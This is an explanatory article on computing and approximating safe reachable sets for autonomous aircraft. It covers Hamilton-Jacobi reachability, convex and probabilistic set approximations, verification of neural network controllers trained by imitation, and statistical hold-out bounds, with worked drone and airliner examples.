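# Imitation learning and convex approximations of safe reachable sets for autonomous aircraft

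## Reachable sets, convex approximations and imitation learning

An autonomous aircraft, such as a drone near a busy airport, has to keep clear of other aircraft without knowing exactly where they will go. Several departures may leave one runway within a short time, and air traffic control may clear each of them for a different route, depending on destination, weather and traffic. *Learning Probabilistic Obstacle Spaces from Data-driven Uncertainty using Neural Networks* (Xiang and Chen, 2024) uses this case to introduce the problem. The drone's software has no access to these clearances. At best, it has a record of earlier departures from the same runway, from which it must work out which part of the sky to avoid.

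A reachable set contains all the states a system can be in at a given time, for its possible starting states, inputs and disturbances. Engineers use reachable sets to bound where other aircraft may be and to find the states from which their own aircraft can still avoid a collision. Computing these sets accurately is slow. In *Reachable Set Approach to Collision Avoidance for UAVs*, Zhou and Baras (2015) simulated two quadrotors that were about four seconds from colliding, and computing the reachable set took about 430 seconds for each aircraft.

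Researchers avoid the delay by replacing the true reachable set with a simple convex shape, estimating it from recorded data, or training a neural network to imitate the slow method. Each shortcut introduces some error. Safety then depends on how much of the margin an engineer can still certify, and on whether the evidence is a proof, a statistical guarantee, a simulation or experience in flight.

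### States, dynamics and reachable sets

A state is a list of numbers that describes an aircraft well enough to predict what it can do next. In a simple model this is position and velocity. The quadrotor model of Zhou and Baras has ten numbers, because it also includes roll, pitch and how fast each is changing. The dynamics are the rule that leads from one state to the next. Wu, Martinez and Chen (2023), in *Fine-Tuned Convex Approximations of Probabilistic Reachable Sets under Data-driven Uncertainties*, write the rule as

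x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), θ(k), w(k)).

Here k is the time step, x is the state, u is the control input, θ represents uncertain parameters such as the aircraft's mass, and w is a disturbance such as wind. The control input can be chosen for one's own aircraft, but for another aircraft it is unknown, like θ and w.

The forward reachable set at time T contains every state x(T) that this rule can produce from any allowed starting state, with any allowed sequence of inputs, parameters and disturbances. Suppose a departing aircraft flies straight ahead at a steady speed between 70 and 80 metres per second. After 10 seconds it is between 700 and 800 metres further on, and after 20 seconds between 1,400 and 1,600. The set widens as T increases. A collision can happen at any moment, so a safety check needs the union of these sets over the whole period, called a reachable tube.

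Reachable sets are harder to compute for real aircraft. *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis* (Althoff, Frehse and Girard, 2021) notes that for many types of system, no algorithm can decide in a finite number of steps whether the system can reach a given state. Practical methods therefore approximate the reachable set with a simpler set that either contains it (an outer approximation) or lies within it (an inner approximation).

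A backward reachable set contains the states that lead to a given target. In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017) take two aircraft in cruise and define the target as all states in which they are closer than the five miles of horizontal separation that the US Federal Aviation Administration requires. One aircraft tries to keep its distance, and the calculation treats the other as a disturbance that always makes the worst possible move. The backward reachable set then contains the states from which the pair can lose separation despite the best control of the first aircraft.

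The largest safe set contains every state from which some control policy can keep the aircraft out of the forbidden states at all later times, whatever the disturbance does. From any state outside this set, no policy can guarantee that. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes such sets by solving a partial differential equation, usually on a grid of states.

### When disturbances have no limit

The departing aircraft in the example above had hard limits on its speed, but many models of wind and sensor noise set no limit on the size of a disturbance. The most common choice is the Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, which gives even an absurdly strong gust a probability above zero. Hewing and Zeilinger (2018) point out in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control for Linear Systems using Probabilistic Reachable Sets* that such a disturbance lacks the finite upper bound that methods planning for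 the worst case need. According to *Probabilistic Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Control Systems* (2024), including every possible disturbance usually makes the reachable set unbounded. The drone would then have to treat the whole sky as off limits.

The way out is to leave the least likely outcomes aside. A probabilistic reachable set (PRS) is a bounded set S that contains the state at a given time with at least a chosen probability α, the confidence level:

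Pr(x(k) ∈ S) ≥ α.

If the speed in the example follows a Gaussian distribution with a mean of 75 metres per second and a standard deviation of 2.5, the interval from 701 to 799 metres is a PRS at the 95% level after 10 seconds. The aircraft may still reach 820 metres in that time, and the model gives the probability that it does.

Many sets satisfy this definition. Xiang and Chen observe that infinitely many regions hold the same share of a distribution, so a designer can look for a small or convenient one. How small it can be depends on what the designer knows about the distribution. Hewing and Zeilinger give a formula for an ellipse that is valid for a distribution of any shape, as long as the mean and covariance (its spread in each direction, and how the directions vary together) are correct. They also give a tighter ellipse that is valid if the distribution is Gaussian. In two dimensions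 at the 95% level, the general ellipse is about 2.6 times as wide as the Gaussian one and has nearly seven times the area. Using the general ellipse therefore gives up much more airspace, but a designer who wrongly assumes a Gaussian may get a set that misses its confidence level.

The confidence level also applies to only one moment at a time. If a drone flies past another aircraft for twenty time steps, with a 95% set at each step, the chance that the other aircraft stays inside all twenty sets can be far lower than 95%. Estimating S from data adds further uncertainty, because an unlucky sample can yield a bad set. Statistical methods such as conformal prediction address this by guaranteeing coverage, the share of actual outcomes that fall inside the estimated set. Conformal prediction sizes the set using errors on held-out cases.

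### Which way an error may go

Designers try to make sure that any error in the approximation is harmless. Depending on the purpose of the set, this means either overestimating or underestimating it.

The region computed for another aircraft must include every position that aircraft could occupy. Suppose a departing aircraft can be anywhere between 700 and 800 metres, but the drone's software computes 700 to 780 and plans a crossing at 790. The plan appears safe, but the two aircraft may collide. If the software had computed 680 to 820, the drone would have taken a slightly longer route. The software should therefore use an outer approximation, which contains the entire true reachable set. If the drone's planned position is outside the approximation at every moment, it is also outside the true set.

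For the aircraft's own safe set, the danger is overestimating its size. A system that is clear of an obstacle now may still be unsafe. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) makes this point for control in general, and *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) makes it for robots among obstacles. Speed alone can make a collision unavoidable while there is still free space ahead.

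Suppose a drone flies straight at a wall at 20 metres per second, cannot turn, and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is v²/(2a), or 40 metres, and its safe set consists of all pairs of distance d and speed v with d ≥ v²/10. At 30 metres from the wall the drone has not yet collided, but even with full braking it will hit the wall at 10 metres per second. If an engineer overestimates the braking as 8 metres per second squared, the computed stopping distance falls to 25 metres, and the state at 30 metres is wrongly classified as safe. Requiring 50 metres at 20 metres per second gives an inner approximation, at least for this speed, because it excludes every state from which the drone cannot stop, along with some from which it can.

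*Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation* (Wetzlinger and Althoff, 2023) states the corresponding rule for backward reachable sets. If the target is an obstacle, the set of states that cannot avoid it should be outer-approximated, and if it is a goal, such as a landing zone, the set of states that can reach it should be inner-approximated. This agrees with the wall example, because overestimating the set of states that cannot avoid the obstacle underestimates the safe set.

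Conservative approximations have drawbacks in both cases. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), an introduction to systems that override unsafe commands, states that computed safe sets may be far smaller than the largest one available. Similarly, Xiang and Chen warn that if obstacle regions are too large, a route planner may find no feasible path. That is itself a safety problem for a fixed-wing aircraft, which cannot stop and wait.

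### Convex shapes

A set is convex if it contains the straight segment between any two of its points, so a disc is convex but a crescent is not. The convex hull of a set is the smallest convex set that contains it. The likely positions of a departing aircraft often form a region that is far from convex. For example, if some departures turn left after take-off and others turn right, the region has two separate lobes.

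Engineers like convex shapes mostly because they simplify computation. In the plane, a convex polygon with n sides is a list of n linear inequalities. A point is inside if all of them hold, so checking a position against a four-sided region takes at most four small calculations. Convex optimisation can test whether two convex sets intersect, or whether a reachable set lies within a safe region, and the calculation is guaranteed to converge. *Ellipsotopes* (2021), a paper on set representations, gives this as the main attraction of convex sets. Convex shapes also suit linear systems. Althoff and colleagues explain that if a system is linear and its starting states and disturbances form convex sets, the reachable set at each moment is convex too. Nonlinear systems generally lack this property, and a convex shape enclosing a nonconvex reachable set has to include states that the system cannot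 reach.

The common shapes trade tightness against convenience:

- A box needs only a lower and an upper limit for each coordinate, but it fits a slanting region badly.
- The convex hull of a set of data points is tighter, though the number of its sides depends on the data and every side adds a constraint to the planning problem.
- A polygon with a fixed number of sides, the choice of Wu and colleagues, keeps the number of constraints under control in exchange for a harder search for the best polygon.
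- A zonotope is a centre point plus a sum of line segments, which makes it cheap to move through linear dynamics or to enlarge, but the intersection of two zonotopes need not be a zonotope.
- An ellipsoid suits Gaussian uncertainty, whose confidence regions are ellipsoids, but adding two ellipsoids does not in general give another, so methods that use them have to approximate again.

A planner usually has to enlarge the reachable set by a required separation. Zhou and Baras do this by placing a ball whose radius is that separation around every point of the other aircraft's reachable set.

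The convex hull of everything another aircraft can reach is safe to use because it is an outer approximation. It fills the gap between the left-turning and right-turning departures, but the drone only loses the use of that gap. The convex hull of a finite sample can leave out reachable positions, because the sample may miss the extremes. *Sample-Based Learning Model Predictive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems* (2019) approximates reachable sets from 1,000 simulated runs and obtains inner approximations of the exact ones. An inner approximation is unsafe for predicting another aircraft's position, because the aircraft could be outside it.

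For the aircraft's own safe set, even the convex hull of safe states can contain unsafe ones. For example, a drone may be able to hover safely on either side of a mast, but the convex hull of those two positions includes the segment between them, which runs through the mast. A convex inner approximation has to stay on one side of the mast.

### Learning from an expert

Imitation learning trains a model to reproduce an expert's outputs from recorded examples, called demonstrations. The expert can be a person or an algorithm. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey, defines the expert as one or more proficient agents, and Schoellig and colleagues include algorithms that give good answers but are too slow to use in operation. Their main example is model predictive control, which uses optimisation to plan a short way ahead, applies the first command and then plans again.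 A network trained on the controller's output is often much faster and takes the same time for every state.

The most direct form of imitation learning is behaviour cloning, which is ordinary supervised learning on recorded pairs of a state x(k) and the action u(k) that the expert took there. One adjusts the parameters of a network π until π(x(k)) is close to u(k) across the pairs.

A small average error on the recorded pairs is weak evidence that the network will fly the aircraft well. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots and other machines, warns that low imitation error does not guarantee success once the network is in control, because success depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states the aircraft then reaches. Small mistakes can carry the aircraft away from the demonstrated states and lead to larger mistakes, a problem known as compounding error.

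Work on reachable sets uses imitation to learn a flight controller, a safe set, or the algorithm that computes a set. These three have different guarantees, and evidence for one does not carry over to another.

A learned flight controller turns states into commands. In *An Integrated Imitation and Reinforcement Learning Methodology for Robust Agile Aircraft Control* (2024), the experts are pilots and demonstrations are scarce. Imitating a pilot who has never had a collision does not guarantee that the controller will avoid one. In the overview by Schoellig and colleagues, guarantees for imitating controllers come from additions to imitation, such as a robustness margin that absorbs the network's error or a step that projects the network's output onto permitted values. Another addition is a safety filter, which replaces or alters any command that would take the aircraft out of the safe set,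 so its reliability depends on the quality of that set.

That safe set can itself be learned from demonstrations. If an expert repeatedly passes up a rewarding shortcut, a learner can infer that the shortcut is forbidden. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proves that an idealised version of this learning procedure recovers the set of states from which the expert could no longer avoid an obstacle, a larger region than the obstacle itself.

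A safety filter needs this region, but the region depends on the expert's own dynamics. In safe demonstrations, the drone in the wall example never flies at 20 metres per second within 40 metres of the wall. A heavier drone that brakes half as hard needs 80 metres to stop, so the learned safe set is too large for it, and a filter using that set could let it hit the wall.

Finally, a network can imitate the algorithm that computes a set. Xiang and Chen's network takes a sample of another aircraft's positions and a confidence level, and returns the four corners of a polygon. They trained it on polygons from a slower method. The network issues no flight commands, so the quantity to check is coverage, which they measure by counting how many of 100,000 positions from the same distribution fall inside each polygon. Any guarantee for the slower method does not automatically apply to the network,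 which adds its own error. The tests support the polygons for the kinds of obstacle in the training data. An airport with different departure routes would introduce a distribution shift, a difference between the situations in the data and those met in use, and the measured coverage might no longer hold.

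## Proofs of safety from an aircraft model

The stopping-distance rule for a drone flying toward a wall is a small proof of safety. It covers every combination of distance and speed, including those that nobody has flown or simulated. Few aircraft have a safe set with such a simple formula. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability instead computes the set numerically from the aircraft's equations of motion.

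### The best achievable margin

The calculation begins with a failure function h(x), which gives the margin between a state x and the forbidden states. It is positive in allowed states, negative in forbidden ones and zero on the border. For two aircraft in cruise, h could be their horizontal distance minus the required five miles.

Safety depends on the smallest margin the aircraft will have from now on, which in turn depends on its controller. The value function V(x) is the largest such minimum that any control policy can achieve:

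V(x) = max over policies of min over times t of h(x(t)).

If V(x) is 3, some policy keeps the margin at 3 or more at all later times, and no policy keeps it above 3. If V(x) is negative, every policy leads to a forbidden state. The safe set is therefore all states with V(x) ≥ 0.

There are far too many policies to compare one by one, but a recursion makes that unnecessary:

V(x) = min{ h(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) }.

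Here f(x, u) is the state one time step after x under the control input u. The smallest margin from now on is the lower of the present margin and the smallest margin from the next step on. The controller cannot change the present margin, so its best choice is the input that leads to the next state with the highest value.

Since V appears on both sides of the equation, a computer solves it by starting with V = h for every state and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. After n passes, the estimate for each state is the best achievable margin over the next n steps. The estimates never rise from one pass to the next, and the calculation is finished when they stop changing.

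Suppose a drone is descending towards a minimum allowed altitude. Its state is its height z above that altitude and its descent rate v. Each second, it drops v metres and can then reduce v by up to 2 metres per second. The margin h is z. The table shows the calculation for two drones descending at 6 metres per second.

| Seconds looked ahead | V from 10 m | V from 14 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 14 |
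| 1 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | −2 | 2 |
| 4 | −2 | 2 |

With full braking, each drone drops 6 + 4 + 2 = 12 metres before it levels off. After one second, the lower drone is still 4 metres above the floor, but it is already certain to finish 2 metres below it. At this descent rate V = z − 12, so the safe set begins at 12 metres.

To include a disturbance w, the calculation lets it make the worst possible choice at every step:

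V(x) = min{ h(x), max over u of min over w of V(f(x, u, w)) }.

If a downdraught can increase the descent rate by up to 0.5 metres per second every second, full braking in the worst case reduces it by only 1.5 metres per second each second. The drone then drops 6 + 4.5 + 3 + 1.5 = 15 metres, so the safe set begins at 15 metres instead of 12.

As the time step shrinks to zero, the recursion becomes a partial differential equation. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, give it in a form equivalent to

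min{ ∂V/∂t + max over u of min over w of ∇V · f(x, u, w), h(x) − V } = 0,

where f is now the rate of change of the state, and V equals h at the end of the period. The product ∇V · f is the rate at which V changes because the state is moving. At every point one of the two terms in the braces is zero. Either V stays constant along the best trajectory, because the tightest moment is still to come, or V equals h, because the tightest moment is now.

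The solution also gives a control rule, which is to apply the input u that achieves the maximum. Following this rule at the edge of the safe set is enough to guarantee safety. Further inside, any other controller can fly the aircraft, including a network that imitates a pilot, so V is a natural basis for a safety filter. SAFE-GIL, a method for collecting demonstrations, uses the same function to push the expert towards dangerous states so that the recordings include recoveries.

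### The cost of a grid

A computer stores V only at the points of a grid, because there are infinitely many states. For a taxiing aircraft with three state variables, Lin and colleagues used 101 points per variable, or about 1.03 million in total. A graphics processor solved the equation in two seconds or less.

Each additional variable multiplies the number of points by 101. Four variables need about 104 million points, and six need about a trillion, or roughly four terabytes at four bytes per value. The ten-variable quadrotor model of Zhou and Baras would need about 10²⁰ points, which no computer can store. A coarser grid has fewer points, but their number still grows exponentially with the number of variables.

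Early implementations in the late 1990s handled two dimensions. When Bayen, Mitchell and colleagues published *Aircraft Autolander Safety Analysis Through Optimal Control-Based Reach Set Computation* (2007), the limit was four or five, depending on the dynamics. It changed little afterwards. In *Probabilistic Flight Envelope Estimation with Application to Unstable Over-Actuated Aircraft* (2020), Yin, Chu and colleagues report that researchers had computed aircraft safe sets directly in at most four dimensions, and in six by splitting the system into smaller parts. Neural networks can replace the grid in higher dimensions, but the result then needs a separate check, usually a statistical one.

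The grid also weakens the proof a little. The numerical solution provably converges to the true V as the grid becomes finer, but any actual grid leaves some error, which can make the computed safe set slightly too large. An engineer who wants a strict inner approximation has to bound that error and subtract it.

### An airliner coming in to land

A flight envelope is the set of states, such as combinations of speed, altitude and flight-path angle, in which an aircraft can operate safely. Manufacturers establish envelopes mainly through flight tests. Yin and colleagues note that conventional envelopes cover slowly changing quantities in steady flight and leave out the aircraft's dynamics. An aircraft can be within the permitted range of speeds but already certain to leave it. Reachability analysis is meant to find such states.

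Bayen and colleagues applied it to the final approach of a DC9-30 airliner, which they modelled with a mass of 60 tonnes. At the time, pilots still operated the flaps by hand, even on aircraft that could otherwise land automatically. An autopilot that took over this task would have to determine when it is safe to change the flap setting.

The model treats the aircraft as a point mass whose state variables are speed, flight-path angle and altitude. Thrust stays at idle, and the controller chooses the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The aircraft must not fly too slowly, exceed 83 metres per second, descend too steeply, climb, or hit the ground with too high a vertical speed. The flaps can be set to 0, 25 or 50 degrees, and each setting has its own lift and stall speed. The stall speed is 79 metres per second with the flaps retracted, just below the speed limit, and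 58 metres per second with full flaps.

Changing from one flap setting to the next takes ten seconds, and the autopilot cannot interrupt the change. The calculation therefore works backwards from the end of the landing. It starts with the 50-degree setting, from which no further change is possible, and finds the states that lead to a safe touchdown. During the change to 50 degrees, a state is safe only if the aircraft can stay within its limits until the change ends and then be in the safe set for 50 degrees. At 25 degrees, a state is safe if the aircraft can land safely at that setting or can safely begin the change to 50 degrees, now or later. The same reasoning then gives the safe set for flaps at zero.

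Without a flap change, an aircraft with its flaps retracted can land safely only from the last few metres above the ground. If the autopilot may extend them, the safe set reaches the top of the computed altitude range. Extending the flaps from 25 degrees to full enlarges the safe set much less, because some states leave the envelope before the ten-second change is over. Even at full flaps, part of the permitted envelope is unsafe, because the aircraft is either too close to a stall to avoid it or too low and descending too steeply to level off in time.

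The three-variable model lets the angle of attack change instantly to any permitted value. For the full-flap setting, Bayen and colleagues also computed a version in which the angle is a fourth state variable and changes by at most 0.35 radians, or about 20 degrees, per second. In this version, an aircraft close to the ground with an angle of 1 degree or 17 degrees can no longer land safely, although from some states higher up it still has time to correct the angle. In general, the safe set of the more realistic model lies inside that of the simpler one. The simpler analysis was mathematically correct, but it classified some states as safe from which an aircraft with this limit cannot land, and an autopilot that relied on it could have flown into one of them.

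Adding more variables would remove more such errors, but the grid soon becomes too large. Yin and colleagues studied a tailless fighter design with 13 control surfaces and other effectors by simulating many flights with extreme control settings instead of using a grid. They recorded which states the aircraft could reach from steady flight and which it could recover from, then used a kernel density estimate to turn these samples into a seven-dimensional envelope. Each successful simulation shows that one recovery exists in the model, but the envelope is an estimate rather than a proof, because its edge depends on a chosen threshold and on the width of the small bump that the method places on each data point.

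### Allowing some time outside normal limits

The autolander analysis classifies each state as either safe or unsafe, which can be too strict in an emergency. A pilot who has lost all engine power may accept an abnormal speed for a few seconds if there is no other way to land safely. *Characterization and Analysis of Emergency Landing Flight Envelopes with Graded Safety Specifications* (Mballo, Ferguson and colleagues, 2026) allows for such brief deviations in its calculation.

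Their aircraft model has the same three state variables and includes a disturbance such as wind, but no thrust. Speeds from 66 to 79 metres per second are nominal. Speeds from 61 to 66 and from 79 to 84 are degraded, meaning tolerable for a limited time, and speeds below 61 or above 84 are forbidden. Every second in the degraded region adds a penalty, which is close to zero near the nominal speeds and rises towards 1 further away. The total penalty must not exceed a limit Q. The aircraft must also touch down at a nominal speed, with a vertical speed of at most 0.91 metres per second.

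The remaining budget becomes an extra state variable, so the grid has four dimensions instead of three. The method is otherwise the same as above, and searches for a policy that lands the aircraft within the limits and the budget, whatever the disturbance.

A parameter λ sets how steeply the cost rises. Mballo and colleagues prove that increasing λ can only shrink the envelope, and that the envelope changes continuously with λ. An engineer can therefore find the smallest λ that meets a requirement by repeatedly halving an interval of λ values. Mballo and colleagues set a budget of 5 and required the envelope to contain at most 35% of the degraded region. The search gave λ = 3.66 and a highest safe altitude of 33.5 metres.

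The case for graded limits is clearest at an altitude of 30 metres, where every state from which the aircraft can land safely is in the degraded region for all three plotted values of λ. An analysis that forbade degraded speeds would find no safe landing from that height.

However, how meaningful the guarantee is depends on the cost and the budget. The cost never exceeds 1 per second, so a budget of 5 permits at least five seconds anywhere in the degraded region, which is a long time when the calculation settles after about ten seconds of flight. The 35% is a share of the state space's volume and is not directly related to the probability of a stall or a structural failure. Mballo and colleagues leave open how to derive the cost from such risks.

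### From a network's outputs to a flight path

So far the controller has been free to choose the best input. A trained network returns one particular command for each state, so we must check whether that command is good enough in every state.

The best-known case in aviation is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It looks up scores in a table and advises the turn with the best score, or no turn. The table takes up more than two gigabytes, so researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce its scores in less than three megabytes. This is imitation learning with an algorithm as the expert. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved properties of individual networks over whole ranges of inputs. For example, one network always advises a strong right turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. They also disproved another property by finding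 an input for which the network gives the wrong advice.

Such a proof covers only a single piece of advice. Whether the aircraft stay apart also depends on how they move and on all the advice that follows. Julian and Kochenderfer included both in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019), which studied networks modelled on the ACAS X family. They bounded the advice that a network can give in each part of the state space and followed every resulting encounter. They proved the networks safe under their limits on how the aircraft move, but looser limits allowed potentially unsafe encounters.

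Proofs about a closed loop, in which the network's commands change the state and the new state determines the next command, generally alternate between two calculations. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics and Controllers*, set them out as follows:

1. Take a set that contains every state the aircraft could be in, and bound the commands that the network can give anywhere in that set.
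2. Move the set through the dynamics for one control interval, allowing every command within the bounds. The result contains every state the aircraft could be in when the network gives its next command.

The two steps then repeat. Both overestimate the set of states the aircraft can reach, so the result is an outer approximation at every step. If this approximation never includes a forbidden state, the aircraft cannot reach one, provided the model is correct.

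### Why the bounds loosen

The excess from one step is a problem because it becomes part of the input to the next. Suppose an aircraft is x metres to the side of its planned track, and each second its controller removes half of the deviation. The new deviation is x − u, with u = x/2. If x starts between 0 and 2, the true range after one second is 0 to 1.

If the calculation keeps only the range of u, 0 to 1, and ignores how u depends on x, it must allow for x = 0 with u = 1 and for x = 2 with u = 0. The computed range is then −1 to 2. The true range halves in width every second, while the computed one grows by half. After ten seconds the true width is 2 millimetres and the computed width is 115 metres, so the bound is still correct but too loose to prove anything useful.

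Simple shapes add a second source of overestimation, which engineers call the wrapping effect. When a box encloses the reachable set, the next step of the calculation includes the box's unreachable corners among the possible starting states.

Lin and colleagues measured the combined loss on a small rover. They trained a network to imitate a model predictive controller that steers the rover around an obstacle, and they allowed errors of up to half a metre in its estimated position. They then computed the unsafe states with NNV, an established toolbox that moves sets forward step by step, and with a Hamilton-Jacobi calculation on a grid. The NNV region was 1.86 times as large as the grid region over half a second and 3.17 times as large over 2.5 seconds. The grid calculation does not accumulate this excess because it stores a value at every grid point and does not have to enclose the whole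 set in a simple shape, but it was possible only because the rover has just three state variables.

Methods that move sets can handle far larger systems. Shen and Chou track how each variable depends on the others to first order, which prevents much of the loss in the example above. They applied their method to six quadrotors coupled as if by springs, a system with 72 state variables. A grid with only ten points per variable would need 10⁷² points. Their calculation covered 100 steps, or two seconds of flight, in about 0.2 seconds. In the position variables, the sets were on average 1.37 times as wide as those from 100,000 simulated runs. The true excess is probably somewhat smaller, since simulations can miss extreme cases.

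Safety remains difficult to prove over longer periods. When Shen and Chou extended the period to five times its original length for a network controlling a single quadrotor, the bounds became infinite in 42% of cases. Among the rest, the median computed volume was 18.6 times the volume from simulation. Splitting the starting set into smaller pieces and following each separately reduced these figures to 24% and 6.2. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (Xu, Serry and colleagues, 2025) also describes long time horizons as a practical limit. It uses backward reachable sets to train a network, then checks the network with conformal prediction instead of a proof.

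Tighter bounds on the network itself help, but they take longer to compute. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (Khalife, Farhood and Garoche, 2026) replaces the usual straight-line bounds on each neuron with quadratic ones and compares this method with other tools on 27 sizes of randomly generated network. NNV's output ranges were between 35% and 104% wider than the quadratic method's. For the largest networks, with 40 inputs and six layers of 64 neurons, CORA, another toolbox, gave ranges 29% wider, but it took 0.12 seconds and the quadratic method took more than six minutes. A closed-loop proof needs new bounds at every control step, so 100 steps would take CORA 12 seconds and the quadratic method more than ten hours.

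### Proofs about networks that imitate a planner

In a second rover experiment, Lin and colleagues analysed a model predictive controller and a network that imitates it. The region from which they could not guarantee safety was consistently larger for the network. Part of the difference comes from imitation errors and part from loose bounds on the network's output. The calculation does not separate the two, so a state in the extra region may be dangerous or may only be hard to prove safe.

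The same experiment shows that simulation can be a poor substitute for a proof. Lin and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs of the expert from each state on the grid, with random errors in its position estimate. The simulations missed many unsafe states that the grid calculation found. A collision from one of these missed states requires a particular sequence of errors, which random sampling rarely produces.

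A Lyapunov function can also prove that a network keeps an aircraft near a desired state, without following sets through time. This function, L(x), is a kind of artificial energy that is lowest at the desired state and falls at every step. If such a function exists, the system must settle at that state. *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification...* (Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues, 2025) improves a method that searches for one by convex optimisation, and applies it to networks including a small one that imitates a model predictive controller.

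The method first describes the network exactly by polynomial equations and inequalities. The most common type of neuron returns y = max(0, x), which is the same as requiring y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y(y − x) = 0. Smooth neurons such as the hyperbolic tangent have no exact description of this kind, so Detailleur and colleagues introduce substitutes that have a similar shape and do. The optimiser then looks for an L that satisfies

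L(x) − L(x⁺) ≥ ‖x‖²,

where x⁺ is the next state and the desired state is at x = 0. It also looks for a region that the system never leaves once inside, and enlarges this region in repeated rounds. Every state in the region leads to the desired state, so the region is an inner approximation of all the states that do.

This proof does not use the expert. It holds for the trained network regardless of how many demonstrations there were or how well the network reproduces them. Proofs based on a robustness margin, by contrast, need a bound on how far the network departs from its expert.

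A stable aircraft is not necessarily safe, because it can pass through an obstacle before settling on its track. The result of Detailleur and colleagues becomes a safety proof if the region that the system never leaves contains no forbidden state. It also requires polynomial dynamics without disturbances and a controller that receives the exact state. Deciding whether a closed loop is stable is NP-hard even with a single neuron, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. A failed search for L therefore does not show that a controller is unstable.

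### Taxiing by camera

A controller that uses a camera never receives the exact state. In the taxiing study by Lin and colleagues, a network uses the image from a wing-mounted camera to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline and which way it is pointing. A simple formula turns the two estimates into a steering command. The aircraft moves at 5 metres per second, and a run counts as a failure if the aircraft gets 10 metres from the centreline.

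They measured the network's errors on images from X-Plane, a flight simulator, instead of analysing the network itself. They then chose limits that contain a given share of these errors and calculated what could happen if the worst error within the limits occurred at every moment. An aircraft that starts on the centreline provably stays on the runway for 20 seconds if the errors stay within limits covering 99.68% of those measured. With limits covering 99.7%, the proof fails for this controller, and the calculation produces a sequence of errors that takes the aircraft off the runway. Other settings of the steering formula remain safe at that level, so the analysis is useful for choosing between designs.

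The figure of 99.68% applies to single images, not to whole runs. Suppose the camera delivers ten images per second and the errors are independent. The chance that at least one of the 200 images in a run has an error outside the limits is then 1 − 0.9968²⁰⁰, or about 47%. One bad estimate will seldom take an aircraft off the runway, but the proof does not cover any run that contains one. In practice, errors are not independent. Glare or a wet surface can cause errors in many consecutive images, and this is the case most likely to lead to an accident.

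### What the proof assumes

All these proofs depend on the model of the aircraft. The autolander study shows that even a reasonable simplification can enlarge the computed safe set, and Bayen and colleagues describe their proofs as "valid only within the limits of this model". The problem is greater when the model is a network trained on flight data. Shen and Chou state that their planner's guarantees hold for the learned dynamics. They suggest adding a measured bound on the model's error, for instance from conformal prediction, but the result is only as certain as that statistical bound. This is one reason aviation authorities also ask for evidence from tests and flight.

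Someone also has to choose a limit for the disturbances. In the example of the descending drone, the edge of the safe set was at 15 metres because the downdraught was assumed to add at most 0.5 metres per second every second. If the real downdraught adds 1 metre per second every second, the drone drops 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 21 metres before it levels off. A drone that started at the certified height of 15 metres would end up 6 metres below the floor. Choosing a very high limit avoids this but can leave no safe states. For example, a downdraught that added 2 metres per second every second would cancel the brakes.

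The sensor is often the hardest part of the aircraft model to describe correctly. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, point out that a slight turn of the camera can change every pixel in an image. Limits on individual pixels wide enough to allow this would also allow almost any other image. Some researchers instead train a second network to generate the images the camera would take from each state, and include that network in the proof. But the generated images may differ from real ones, so the computed set may omit states that the real system can reach.

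Estornell and colleagues describe how each object moves and rotates in the image as the state changes, so they don't need a learned image generator. This description gives upper and lower limits for every pixel, and they pass these limits through the network and then through the dynamics. They demonstrate the method on standard simulated tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart, where a few simple shapes make up the whole image. To use it for a taxiing aircraft, an engineer would need a similar description of everything that can appear in front of the camera, including shadows, rain and other vehicles.

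## Statistical guarantees for reachable sets estimated from data

The proofs above require equations of motion and bounds on the disturbances. The drone's engineers may have neither for an aircraft taking off from a nearby runway, but they do have recordings of earlier departures. They can draw a region around the recorded positions, though the next aircraft may still fly outside it. Statistical methods can put an upper bound on how often this happens, provided that future departures resemble the recorded ones.

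### Testing a set on fresh samples

In the simplest approach, called the hold-out method, an engineer fits a set to part of the data and then checks that set, unchanged, against N samples held back from the fitting. A sample that falls outside the set is a miss, and p is the unknown probability of a miss.

Suppose p is greater than some limit ε. Each fresh sample then falls inside with a probability below 1 − ε, so the chance that all N fall inside is below (1 − ε)^N. The engineer chooses N large enough that

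(1 − ε)^N ≤ β.

A set with p > ε then passes the test without a miss with probability at most β. If there are no misses, the engineer can state with confidence 1 − β that p is at most ε. For ε = 5% and β = 0.1%, N is 135.

The percentage ε limits how often the set fails to contain an aircraft, so ε = 5% corresponds to a 95% confidence level for a probabilistic reachable set. A second percentage, β, limits the risk that a set with a failure rate above ε passes the test by chance.

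A test with k misses can also support a guarantee, if

Σ C(N, j) ε^j (1 − ε)^(N−j) ≤ β, summed over j = 0, …, k.

The left side is the probability of k or fewer misses when each sample misses with probability ε. Allowing one miss raises N from 135 to 181 in the example.

This bound holds for any shape and any dynamics, however the set was made. But the samples must be independent and the set must stay fixed. If the engineer enlarges the set after a miss, the new test needs new samples, because the set now depends on the old ones. Taking 135 positions from a single flight does not give 135 independent samples, and 135 flights from one calm afternoon provide little evidence about departures in a storm.

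### Using the same data to fit the set

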